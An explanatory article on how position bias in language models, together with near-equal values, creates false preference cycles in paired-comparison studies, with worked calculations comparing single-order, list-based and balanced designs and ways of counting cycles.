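# How position bias and near-equal preferences produce false preference cycles in language models

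## Paired choices, preference cycles and position bias

A paired comparison asks for a choice between two options. Psychologists and economists have long used paired comparisons to find out what people prefer, and researchers now use them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. With enough pairs, the answers may form a ranking, but sometimes a model picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. This is a preference cycle, and it can arise in two ways. The model may have no consistent ordering of the three options. Or it may value them almost equally and lean towards whichever comes first in the prompt, in which case the order of the options produces the cycle, and the model's underlying values can still be consistent.

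In this example, a model compares three wrongs of nearly equal gravity: breaking a promise, telling a lie and revealing a secret. It sees two at a time and has to name the worse one. One wrong "beats" another when the model names it as worse, and "value" means gravity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which lists two situations, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is morally worse, and allows only a number in reply. The experiment presents every pair in both orders because earlier work had found position bias in models.

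### From single answers to a cycle

A language model normally draws its words from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different replies, and one answer is weak evidence of a preference. Researchers therefore repeat the question. If the model names the broken promise in 60 of 100 answers when choosing between a broken promise and a lie, the promise has a majority and beats the lie at a rate of 60%. Some experiments don't repeat the question. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, read the probabilities of the two permitted answers directly from the model and rescaled them to sum to 1, which also gives each pair a rate and a winner.

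In a preference cycle, the first of three options beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by a majority. For example, the promise might beat the lie, the lie beat the secret, and the secret beat the promise. No ranking can reproduce this, because the wrong at the top of a ranking must beat both others, and in a cycle every wrong loses once. Three pairs with two possible winners each allow eight patterns of majorities. Six match the possible rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction, so a chooser that decided every pair by coin toss would produce a cycle one time in four (own calculation).

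Researchers care about cycles because they read them as evidence that a model has no stable values. Song and colleagues count a chooser as rational only if a single utility scale can reproduce its choices, which is impossible when the choices form a cycle. If that reading is right, it makes little sense to ask which of the three wrongs the model treats as worst, or to compare its ranking with a human one.

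### The value gap and the pull of position

Suppose the model does have a fixed gravity for each wrong. The value gap between two wrongs is the difference between their gravities, before any effect of presentation. Position bias, written b, is the advantage an option gets from its place in the prompt, measured on the same scale. For two options i and j, with "gap" standing for the value of i minus the value of j:

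chance of choosing i when i comes first = s(gap + b)

chance of choosing i when i comes second = s(gap − b)

Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. A positive b favours the option shown first, and a negative b favours the one shown second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to separate a model's preferences from the effect of option order in more than 410,000 judgments by 21 models. Without b, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Davidson and Beaver added a term for order in 1977.

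Suppose b is 0.5 and the promise is graver than the lie by 0.1. The model names the promise as worse in 65% of answers when the promise comes first and in 40% when it comes second. If the lie is instead paired with killing a stranger, at a gap of 4, the model names the killing 99% of the time when it comes first and 97% when it comes second (own calculation). The bias is the same size in both pairs, but it changes the model's usual answer only in the close pair.

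Near-indifference means that the gap between two values is smaller than the bias, so the order of presentation can decide the choice. The values need not be equal. With a bias b of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 still counts as near-indifference, although an unbiased model would name the more serious wrong in 60% of answers at that gap (own calculation). Whether a choice that flips with the order should itself count as a sign of indifference is a separate dispute.

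The same bias can produce a false cycle. Suppose the promise has a gravity of 0.2, the lie 0.1 and the secret 0, and b is still 0.5. If the promise comes before the lie, the lie before the secret, and the secret before the promise, the first-placed wrong wins all three comparisons, with 65%, 65% and 57% of the answers (own calculation). The majorities then form an artifact cycle, even though the gravity values rank the three wrongs. How often such cycles appear depends on how the experimenter orders the wrongs in each pair.

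A choice rate from one order cannot separate the preference gap from position bias. A gap of 0.6 with no bias would also produce the 65% rate for the promise over the lie. Reversing the order gives the second equation needed to estimate both. The same pair then gives 40%, whereas a gap of 0.6 with no bias would have given 65% again.

Using a single b for each model is a simplification. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had language models pick the better of two answers and found that GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on one set of tasks and towards the first on another. So b depends on the kind of question as well as the model, and an estimate from one experiment may not apply to another.

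Label bias is the advantage an option gets from the letter, number or name attached to it. For example, a model may favour "A" or "1" wherever it appears. In the moral prompt above, the first situation is always number 1, so a bias towards the first place and a bias towards the number 1 would produce identical answers. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through positions A to D and found that some models avoid D, but the test could not show whether the letter or the last place was the cause. Researchers disagree about which matters more. The review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, covers one result in which labels outweigh position, another in which 43 models favour "A" even after the options are shuffled, and others in which models favour the last option.

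A label's effect on cycles depends on whether it stays with the slot or the option. If it stays with the slot, as in the moral prompt, its pull adds to b. If it stays with the option, so that the promise is "A" in every comparison, its pull adds to the promise's value every time. That can wrongly rank the promise first, but it cannot by itself create a cycle, because values plus fixed bonuses still form a ranking.

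### Three conditions on the rates

A cycle depends only on which option wins each pair. The win rates contain more information, and choice theorists have set out several conditions these rates should meet.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C by majority, then A beats C by majority. If a model chooses the promise over the lie 60% of the time and the lie over the secret 60% of the time, it meets this condition if it chooses the promise over the secret 55% of the time, but not if it does so 45% of the time. When there are no exact ties, failing the condition is the same as having a preference cycle.

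Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C by at least the larger of the other two margins. If A beats B at 60% and B beats C at 70%, a rate of 75% for A over C passes, while 65% meets only the weak form. The basic formula without b always satisfies the strong form, because the gap from promise to secret is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Position bias can violate the strong form without producing a cycle. For example, the two smaller gaps could be widened to 0.4 each, with b still at 0.5. If the promise is listed before the lie, the lie before the secret, and the secret before the promise, then the promise beats the lie and the lie beats the secret at 71% each, but the promise beats the secret at only 57% (own calculation).

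The triangle inequality, by contrast, allows the chooser's ranking to change between answers, as long as each answer comes from some ranking. The rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must then sum to at most 2. Any one ranking can include at most two of these preferences, because all three would form a cycle, and averaging over rankings cannot raise the sum above 2.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the difference with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She always picks the one nearer to the building where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, each of which gives a different ranking of the places by distance, and she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle, but the rates sum to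 2 and each choice followed a ranking. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30%. She usually picks A over C, so there is no majority cycle, but the rates sum to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not establish that anyone's preferences are intransitive.

The triangle inequality does not identify position bias either. The artifact cycle of promise, lie and secret sums to 1.87 and passes. If the options were presented in the same orders, a model that always named the first one would reach 3 and fail (own calculation). That model might still have a consistent ranking that does not show in its answers.

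### Position bias in current models

Recent models show position bias in both directions and to very different degrees. In *PerSo* (2026), a social intelligence benchmark that presented two persuaders in random order, 12 of 15 models picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek, picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time, so b is negative for them.

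An overall share near one half is weak evidence that b is zero, because pulls in opposite directions on different questions cancel out. For example, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that keeping the options in one fixed order shifted the total share of abstentions by only 0.21 percentage points, even though 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and an abstention purely because of the options' positions.

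*Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reordering options changes a model's answer more often when the choice is close. The researchers first had Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, score each option separately, so that order could not affect the measure of certainty. They then shuffled lists of 20 options. The shuffle changed more than a third of the answers when the top option held less than 80% of the probability in the separate scores, but 7% when it held at least 99.9%. When the model was given the whole list, the probability it assigned to its answer averaged 93% or more in both groups, so a confident answer in one order is poor evidence of a wide value gap. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna also changed 13% of its answers on average across five benchmarks. All of these questions have a correct answer, and most offer more than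 two options. With only two options, Qwen3-8B changed about 5% of its answers.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in actual pairs. Across more than 150,000 judgments by 15 models from 2023 and 2024, models kept their choice after a swap more often when the two answers differed more in quality. Chance variation does not explain the flips, since the most capable models repeated their choice more than 95% of the time when they saw the identical prompt again. But the link with quality is partly a result of how quality was measured. The measure comes from the same judgments and counts a flipped choice as a tie, so frequent flips push the measured difference towards zero. The separate scores that Huang and colleagues used do not have this problem.

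Some evidence, however, suggests that position bias is mostly a problem of small models, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to multiple-choice exam questions through all four positions. When the models answered directly, without worked examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no variation. In Chinese, though, GPT-5.2 varied by 20.8 points even when told to think step by step.

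That may offer little reassurance to anyone studying promises and lies. A strong model can usually identify the right answer to an exam question, so the options are a distant pair and the formula predicts a small effect of order even if b is considerable. Accuracy on exam questions does not show whether long reasoning reduces b or only widens the gap between the options by finding the right answer.

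## Each pair shown in only one order

In a single-order design, the researcher shows each pair in only one order, which halves the number of questions. Some larger studies also contain single-order tests. *Do large language models rank moral values?* presents every pair in both orders but tests for cycles within each order separately, so position bias affects each test as it would in a single-order design.

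Since s gives 50% at 0, the option shown first wins a majority of answers unless the other option is better by more than b. The exact shape of s doesn't change this rule. For example, the statistics package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) lets users replace the logistic curve with two other symmetric curves, and both also give 50% at 0. The shape affects only the size of the majority, and so how reliably a limited number of answers reveals it.

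The calculations below assume that b is positive. For a model that leans towards the option shown second, the same results hold with the two positions swapped.

### Three options with close values

Take the promise, the lie and the secret again, now called A, B and C. Their values are still 0.2, 0.1 and 0, but b is 0.4. With A shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the rates are as follows (own calculation):

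A over B: s(0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4) = s(0.5) = 62%

B over C: s(0.1 − 0 + 0.4) = s(0.5) = 62%

C over A: s(0 − 0.2 + 0.4) = s(0.2) = 55%

As before, the majorities form a cycle. Now suppose another researcher reverses all three orders:

B over A: s(0.1 − 0.2 + 0.4) = s(0.3) = 57%

C over B: s(0 − 0.1 + 0.4) = s(0.3) = 57%

A over C: s(0.2 − 0 + 0.4) = s(0.6) = 65%

There is still a cycle, but it runs the other way. Both researchers would report that the model has no stable ranking, but they would disagree about the winner of every pair, even though the values are the same in both studies.

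Playing at home in sport is like being shown first. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results of seven baseball teams and estimates a home advantage of 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Detroit, Toronto and New York have estimated strengths of 1.48, 1.33 and 1.28. If Detroit hosted Toronto, Toronto hosted New York, and New York hosted Detroit, the home team would be the favourite each time, with a 61%, 59% and 53% chance of winning (own calculation). The favourites would form a cycle even though the model gives each team a fixed strength.

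### Orders drawn at random and then kept

Researchers often let a computer decide which option goes first. Suppose it tosses a coin once for each pair, and the study keeps that order for every answer. Three options then form a cycle with probability 1/4 if both adjacent value gaps (best to middle and middle to worst) are below b, and never otherwise.

In a cycle of three options, each option wins one comparison and loses the other. If the best option leads the middle one by more than b, it leads the worst by even more, so it wins both its comparisons whichever order the pairs are shown in, and there is no cycle. If the middle option leads the worst by more than b, so does the best, so the worst loses both its comparisons and there is again no cycle. A cycle therefore needs both adjacent gaps to be below b.

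When both are below b, the coin decides both adjacent pairs. What happens in the remaining pair depends on the outer gap, from best to worst:

- If the outer gap is also below b, the coin decides all three pairs. Two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles, which gives 1/4.
- If the outer gap is above b, the best option always beats the worst. A cycle then requires the worst to beat the middle option and the middle option to beat the best. Both tosses have to fall the right way, which again gives 1/4 (own calculation).

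So as three options get closer in value, the chance of a cycle jumps from 0 to 1/4 when the larger adjacent gap drops below b. It stays at 1/4 even if the three values become identical.

The proof assumes that b is the same for all pairs. If b varies from pair to pair, cycles can appear where the rule excludes them. For example, the values could still be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, but with a bias of 0.5 when A meets C and 0.05 in the other two pairs. A then beats B and B beats C in any order, while C beats A whenever C comes first, so half of all draws produce a cycle (own calculation). Such variation is plausible, but the shift that Shi and colleagues found in GPT-4 was between whole sets of tasks, so it is little evidence of how much b varies between pairs within a single study.

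The 1/4 applies only when three options lie close enough together, so the rate for a whole study also depends on how often that happens. We can assume for convenience that the values are independent random draws, spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that b is a fraction of that range. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, study a general model of this type, in which each option has a random value from 0 to 1 and the chance that one option beats another depends on their two values. The expected number of cycles is then the number of triples (sets of three options) multiplied by the chance that a single triple forms a cycle.

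That chance takes three steps to work out (own calculation):

1. The gap between the lowest and the middle value exceeds b with probability (1 − b)³. To see this, subtract b from the two higher values. Every such triple then becomes an ordinary triple in a range of length 1 − b. The same holds for the gap between the middle and the highest value.
2. Both gaps exceed b with probability (1 − 2b)³ if b is at most 0.5, by the same argument applied twice. If b is larger, the range has no room for two such gaps.
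3. Both gaps are therefore below b with probability 1 − 2(1 − b)³ + (1 − 2b)³, which simplifies to 6b²(1 − b).

The share of triples that cycle is a quarter of this, or 1.5b²(1 − b), for b up to 0.5. That is 1.35% at b = 0.1, 4.8% at 0.2, 9.45% at 0.3 and 18.75% at 0.5. Above 0.5 the formula is (1 − 2(1 − b)³)/4, which reaches 25% at b = 1, where the order decides every pair. Because the first formula depends on b², doubling a small bias nearly quadruples the number of cycles.

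The number of cycles depends a good deal on how the options' values are assumed to be distributed. If eight options are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbours are about 0.14 apart and a bias of 0.1 produces no cycles, whereas eight random draws would give an average of 0.76 cycles among their 56 triples. With a bias of 0.2, only the six sets of three adjacent options can form cycles when the spacing is even, and the average is 1.5 cycles, compared with 2.7 for random draws (own calculation). Random draws produce more cycles because they leave some options with nearly equal values, and cycles form among those options.

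Clustered values raise the rate further. In the baseball data, five of the seven teams have similar strengths, and in eight of the 35 triples both gaps between adjacent teams are smaller than the home advantage. If each pair of teams met at only one ground, chosen by a coin toss, an average of two triples (5.7%) would form cycles. For a bias of that size relative to the range, the formula for evenly spread values gives 4.3% (own calculation). A researcher who compares similarly serious outcomes should therefore expect more false cycles than the formula gives.

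The cycle rate in a single study can also be far from the average. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya prove that the number of cycles varies much more between studies when some values are more likely than others to be part of a cycle, as they are here. An option at the end of the range has neighbours on only one side, so for a small b it is in a third as many cycles as an option in the middle (own calculation). Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's result implies that the variation in the share of cyclic triples shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options. With seven or ten options, a rate well above the formula's is therefore weak evidence that something other than position bias is causing cycles.

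### One list for all pairs

A simple program often pairs each option on a list with those below it, so the option higher on the list is always shown first. A study that does this produces far fewer cycles, but its ranking can be wrong.

Suppose the list is P, Q, R, and all the value gaps are below b. P appears first in both its comparisons and wins both, and Q appears first against R and wins. The majorities therefore form the ranking P, Q, R whatever the values are. If the list is C, B, A, with the values and bias of the opening example, C beats B and B beats A at 57% each, and C beats A at 55%. This ranking reverses the true one and contains no cycle (own calculation). The rates do break strong stochastic transitivity, since 55% is less than 57%, but a researcher who looks only for cycles would miss the problem.

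A list can still produce a cycle, under narrow conditions. There are two possible cycles to check.

In one cycle, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. R appears second against P, so it wins only if it is better by more than the bias b. Q appears second against P and loses, so it is better than P by less than b, if at all. The same is true of R against Q. These conditions can all hold only if the list runs from worst to best, P then Q then R, with both adjacent gaps below b and the gap between P and R above b.

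In the other cycle, Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. For this to happen, Q would have to be better than P by more than b, and R better than Q by more than b. R would then be better than P by more than 2b and could not lose to it, so this cycle is impossible (own calculation).

For example, let P, Q and R have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, with b at 0.6. P beats Q and Q beats R, each with 52% of the answers, because the bias is slightly larger than each gap of 0.5. But R beats P with 60%, because the bias is smaller than the gap of 1 (own calculation). If the researcher reverses the list, R comes first against both others and Q comes first against P, so the cycle disappears and the majorities show the true ranking.

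The outer gap is below b in two cases. Either all three values fall in the top stretch of length b, with probability b³, or the lowest value falls below that stretch and the other two lie within b above it, with probability 3b²(1 − b). These sum to 3b² − 2b³. Both adjacent gaps are below b with probability 6b²(1 − b), as found earlier, so the probability that they are below b while the outer gap is above it is the difference, 3b² − 4b³. A cycle also requires the list to run from worst to best, which happens one time in six in a random list. The share of triples that cycle is therefore b²(3 − 4b)/6 for b up to 0.5 (own calculation).

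The cycle rate is 0.43% at b = 0.1, 1.47% at 0.2 and 2.7% at 0.3. It peaks at 1/24, or about 4.2%, at b = 0.5, then follows (1 − b)²(4b − 1)/6 and falls to 0 at b = 1 (own calculation). Fewer cycles can therefore mean more bias. As b grows past half the range, the results look more and more consistent because list order replaces the model's values altogether.

But few real lists are random. A researcher may sort crimes by severity or outcomes by the number of lives lost. If the list runs from worst to best in the model's own values, the factor of one sixth drops out, and the rates are 2.6%, 8.8% and 16.2% at b = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a peak of 25% at 0.5. If it runs from best to worst, position bias produces no cycles, because it only reinforces the true ranking (own calculation). If the model favours the option shown second, the list from best to worst produces the cycles instead.

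### Each option first equally often

A researcher might show each pair in only one order but have every option come first equally often. Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, treats the advantage of coming first as a home-field advantage and reviews schedules that balance each team's home and away games. Butler shows that when these games are properly balanced, ranking teams by points agrees with ranking them by estimated strength, despite the home advantage.

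This arrangement is the worst of the three for cycles, though. With three options, each can come first exactly once only if the orders form a ring, such as A before B, B before C, and C before A. If the bias is strong enough to decide all three pairs, they will form a cycle. The opening example used a ring, which is why it cycled in both directions.

With a weaker bias, the result depends on which way the ring runs. If the best option is shown before the middle one, the middle one before the worst, and the worst before the best, a cycle requires the worst option to beat the best, so the gap between those two must be below b. If the ring runs the other way, a cycle occurs whenever both adjacent gaps are below b. Averaging the probabilities of a cycle in the two directions gives (9b² − 8b³)/2 for b up to 0.5. The table compares the three arrangements for three options with evenly spread values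 (own calculation).

| Bias b, as a share of the range of values | Order of each pair drawn at random | All pairs follow one random list | Each option first once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35% | 0.43% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 1.47% | 14.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.45% | 2.7% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

When a coin decides the order of each of three pairs, six of the eight possible results match some list and the other two form a ring. The rate for random orders is therefore three quarters of the list rate plus one quarter of the ring rate. At b = 0.2, for example, it is 0.75 × 1.47% + 0.25 × 14.8% = 4.8%.

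A researcher who reports a cycle from a single-order design also needs to report the order of each pair. Without that order, a reader can't tell whether a 5% rate of cycles is about what a modest bias would produce or more than any bias could produce on its own. For instance, a random list never gives an expected rate above 4.2% when the values are evenly spread.

### Why more answers do not help

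In a single-order design, repeating each question makes an artifact cycle more certain, because every repetition carries the same bias.

In the opening example, the true rates are 62%, 62% and 55%, and a study finds a cycle if the three sample majorities all go the same way round. With n answers to a pair whose true rate is p, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) around p. By the normal approximation, with 20 answers a pair, the chance that the observed share is above one half is 87% for each of the two pairs at 62% and 67% for the pair at 55%. Multiplying the three chances gives 51%. A cycle in the opposite direction appears by accident in another 0.5% of studies, so about 52% find a cycle (own calculation).

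The table extends this to other numbers of answers and adds a model with the same values but no position bias. The single-answer row is exact, and the other rows use the normal approximation, which in effect splits exact ties evenly (own calculation).

| Answers per pair | Studies with a cycle, b = 0.4 | Studies with a cycle, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 25% |
| 20 | 52% | 23% |
| 100 | 83% | 16% |
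| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 0.02% |

With one answer per pair, the two models look almost the same, and most of the cycles are due to chance. With more answers per pair, the unbiased model's cycles disappear, while the biased model shows a cycle nearly every time. So a researcher who repeats each question 2,000 times and still finds the cycle can rule out chance, but not position bias.

Significance tests have the same problem. With 2,000 answers per pair, even the narrowest majority in the example, 55%, is about 4.5 standard errors above one half, so all three preferences would be statistically significant. The model would repeat them, but only as long as the order stayed the same.

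Some models' answers barely vary, so a false cycle can appear in most studies even when each pair is asked only once. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models which of two European parties was more right-wing and recorded the probability of each answer. For GPT-6 Luna, 74% of these probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with open weights. In the choice formula, nearly certain answers correspond to large gaps between values and a large bias. Suppose the values in the opening example were 2, 1 and 0 and the bias were 4, which keeps the bias the same size relative to the gaps. The rates would then be 99%, 99% and 88%, and a single answer to each pair would show a cycle in 87% of studies instead of 28% (own calculation).

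This applies only if each pair's order stays fixed. If the order is randomized for every answer, the repeated answers cover both orders and the design is nearly balanced.

### How to count cycles

Studies with more than three options need a measure of how cyclic the results are overall. In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) proposed counting the cycles of three, which they called circular triads. Longer cycles need no separate count because, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya explain, each one contains a cycle of three. A complete set of results therefore forms a ranking exactly when it has no circular triads.

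Cycles of three options can be counted from each option's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it has beaten. Adding these up over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the remaining triples are cycles. For example, if five options have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, then 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9 of the 10 triples have no cycle, which leaves one cycle (own calculation). It must involve the three options with two wins each, since one of the other options won all its comparisons and the other lost all of them.

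The baseline is a chooser that tosses a coin for each pair, which averages one cycle in every four triples, whatever the number of options. A model with perfectly consistent values gives the same results if each pair is shown in only one order, picked at random, and the model's position bias is larger than every gap in value between options. Counting cycles therefore can't distinguish this model from the coin-tosser.

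A quarter is also close to the highest share possible when there are many options. The maximum number of cycles among n options is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. With 30 options, the maximum is 1,120 of the 4,060 triples, or 27.6%, while coin tosses produce 1,015 on average. The maximum occurs when all options win equally often, or as close to equally as possible if n is even. A full bias reaches it when the number of options is odd and each comes first equally often. In that case, five of the ten triples cycle with five options, and 14 of 35 with seven (own calculation).

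Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the maximum possible number. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect ranking. In a study of 30 options with evenly spread values and a random order within each pair, a model with consistent values would score about 0.83 on average at b = 0.2, and about 0.09 if the bias decided every pair. The same fully biased model would score 1 if every pair followed the order of a single list (own calculation). The coefficient therefore depends on both the model and the study design, so scores are not comparable between studies that ordered the options within pairs differently.

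Some researchers instead report whether a set of results contains at least one cycle. This measure depends heavily on the number of options. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns of winners. Only n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) match a ranking. For a fully biased model and random orders, all patterns are equally likely, which gives the following chances of at least one cycle (own calculation):

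| Options | Patterns that form a ranking | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 25% |
| 4 | 24 of 64 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 120 of 1,024 | 88% |
| 7 | 5,040 of 2,097,152 | 99.8% |

The expected share of cyclic triples is 25% in every row. Only the number of chances to find a cycle has grown.

Even a modest bias can produce cycles in most studies. With the same eight equally spaced options and b = 0.2, a coin toss decides the winner only in the seven pairs of neighbours. A cycle appears whenever the worse option wins in two successive pairs of neighbours, which happens in 94 of the 128 possible outcomes of the seven tosses. So 73% of studies would contain at least one cycle, although only 2.7% of triples cycle on average and the model's values are perfectly consistent (own calculation).

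Gupta and Kumar (2026) found a similar pattern in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time, and judged each pair three times. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the model, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one. On fluency, one model had at least one cycle in 67% of documents. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low average hides widespread inconsistency, and they recommend that studies report the share of documents with at least one cycle. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so a document counts towards that share even if only 1.8% of its triples are cycles. If coin tosses decided every comparison, more than 99.9% of documents would have at least one cycle (own calculation). Their other recommendation, to report how the cycle rate varies between documents,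 is more useful because it shows whether cycles are concentrated in a few documents or spread thinly across all of them.

In their coherence results, the document with the most cycles had 17 cyclic triples out of 56 (30.4%). Random choices would give 14 cyclic triples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and the maximum possible is 20 (own calculation). The model's choices on that document were therefore about as cyclic as random ones. The model may have had no preference among the summaries, or it may have had a consistent but weak preference that something else in the prompt outweighed.

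Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few results as possible. The repaired rankings agreed no better with human ones overall, which they took as a sign that the cycles were scattered noise rather than a systematic bias. This test is better at ruling out a bias towards particular summaries than a bias towards a position. If the order within each pair is random, position bias favours different summaries in different pairs, so it would also look like scattered noise.

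Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, ran an experiment close to the random-order case. Three small language models decided which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority, based on their records. For each data set, the researchers chose 30 cases, showed each model all 435 pairs and randomized the order within each pair. They also tested larger sets of cases, using 40% of the pairs, and found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew.

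Pokharel and colleagues read this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, in which close pairs are harder to decide than distant ones. Their version of the model spaces the options evenly, so each new option extends the range of values. As options are added, most triples contain widely separated options, and the share of triples that form cycles falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of options. The language models' share of cycles did not fall this way.

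The evidence does not support that conclusion, because the researchers varied the number of cases by taking random subsets of a fixed collection and averaging the results over 100 repetitions. A random triple from a random subset is just a random triple from the whole collection, so the average share of cycles has to stay about the same whatever causes them. The formula 1.5b²(1 − b) also gives a constant share, since it doesn't contain the number of options. The result is therefore equally compatible with position bias acting on close pairs and with a real inconsistency.

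Pokharel and colleagues suggest that users first test a model on a small complete set of pairs, and that if the coefficient of consistency is low, no amount of additional data will fix the problem. This is true of more answers in the same order, as the 2,000-answer case shows, but answers in the reverse order can reveal a ranking that didn't show in the original order.

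## Every pair shown in both orders

In a balanced design, the researcher shows each pair equally often in both orders and pools the answers. The pooled rate is the average of the rates in the two orders:

chance of choosing i = [s(gap + b) + s(gap − b)]/2

This average is above one half exactly when the gap is positive, however large b is. The average is above one half when s(gap + b) is greater than 1 − s(gap − b), which equals s(b − gap) because s is symmetric (1 − s(x) = s(−x)). Since s always rises, this happens exactly when gap + b is greater than b − gap, which means the gap is positive (own calculation). Cai and colleagues prove the same result.

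In the example with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C and a bias of 0.4, the averages are (own calculation):

A over B: [s(0.5) + s(−0.3)]/2 = 52.4%

B over C: [s(0.5) + s(−0.3)]/2 = 52.4%

A over C: [s(0.6) + s(−0.2)]/2 = 54.8%

The majorities now give the true ranking, although the same values and bias produced a cycle in each of the two single-order studies.

The proof treats each pair separately, so b can differ between pairs in both size and direction. It does assume that, within a pair, coming first has the same effect on both options. This could be wrong if, for example, a shocking act gains more from coming first than a dull one.

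*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a version for sport that drops this assumption and gives each team one strength at home and another away. In that version, the pooled majorities rank the options by the sum of their two strengths (own calculation), so there is still no cycle, although the ranking may not be the one the researcher wanted.

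Tests on recent models fit the theory. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 15 models compare sets of 30 short factual answers, with every pair shown in both orders. They estimated a position bias of 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8. At those values, GPT-5.1 would pick the first of two equally good answers 72% of the time, and Opus 80% (own calculation). A ranking that ignored the order still found the five best answers for both models. However, this was an easy test because the five best answers were clearly better than the rest. Opus also judged only one set.

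### Smaller margins and more noise

Averaging the two orders pulls every rate towards one half. In the example, the effect is tiny: the rate for A over B is 52.4%, compared with 52.5% for an unbiased model. But with values of 2, 1 and 0 and a bias of 4, the rate falls from 73% to 52% (own calculation).

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives a formula for how much averaging over both orders weakens the measured effect of a value gap. Let D be the share of answers that go to the first of two equally good options, minus the share that go to the second. For options close in value, averaging multiplies the measured effect by about 1 − D². A model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so only 36% of the effect remains. In the paper's data, averaging left Llama-4-Scout's measured sensitivity to quality at 54% of the figure obtained after adjusting for position.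 One version of DeepSeek-R1 picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, which would leave less than 4% of the effect (own calculation).

Chance cycles are more likely when margins are small. With 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, about 23% of studies of A, B and C would find a cycle. The figure falls to 16% with 100 answers and 0.02% with 2,000 (own calculation, normal approximation). An unbiased model would produce almost the same rates. In the single-order design, more answers made the cycle nearly certain.

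A balanced study needs more answers when the bias is strong. With values of 2, 1 and 0 and a bias of 4, the researcher needs about 17 times as many answers as with an unbiased model to establish with the same confidence that A beats B, provided exactly half the answers come from each order. If a coin decides the order separately for every answer, the number rises to about 160 times, because chance variation in the split between orders adds noise (own calculation). Randomizing the order of each answer also removes the bias on average, but when the bias is strong, fixing equal numbers in advance requires far fewer answers.

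### Counting only choices that survive the swap

A researcher can count A as preferred to B only if A wins a majority in each order, instead of pooling the answers. A preference that passes this test is called an order-robust choice. If every preference has to pass it, a fixed position bias cannot produce a cycle.

Suppose A beats B in both orders. A's win from first place means gap + b is positive, and its win from second place means gap − b is positive. The two add up to twice the gap, so the gap is positive and A has the higher value. A cycle of order-robust choices would therefore require A to have a higher value than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible (own calculation).

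The same argument rules out cycles of four or more options, even if b differs in size and direction from pair to pair. It also holds if each option has its own advantage from coming first, as in Butler and Whelan's version with separate home and away strengths. If A beats B in both orders, A's two strengths must add up to more than B's, so wins in both orders cannot form a cycle.

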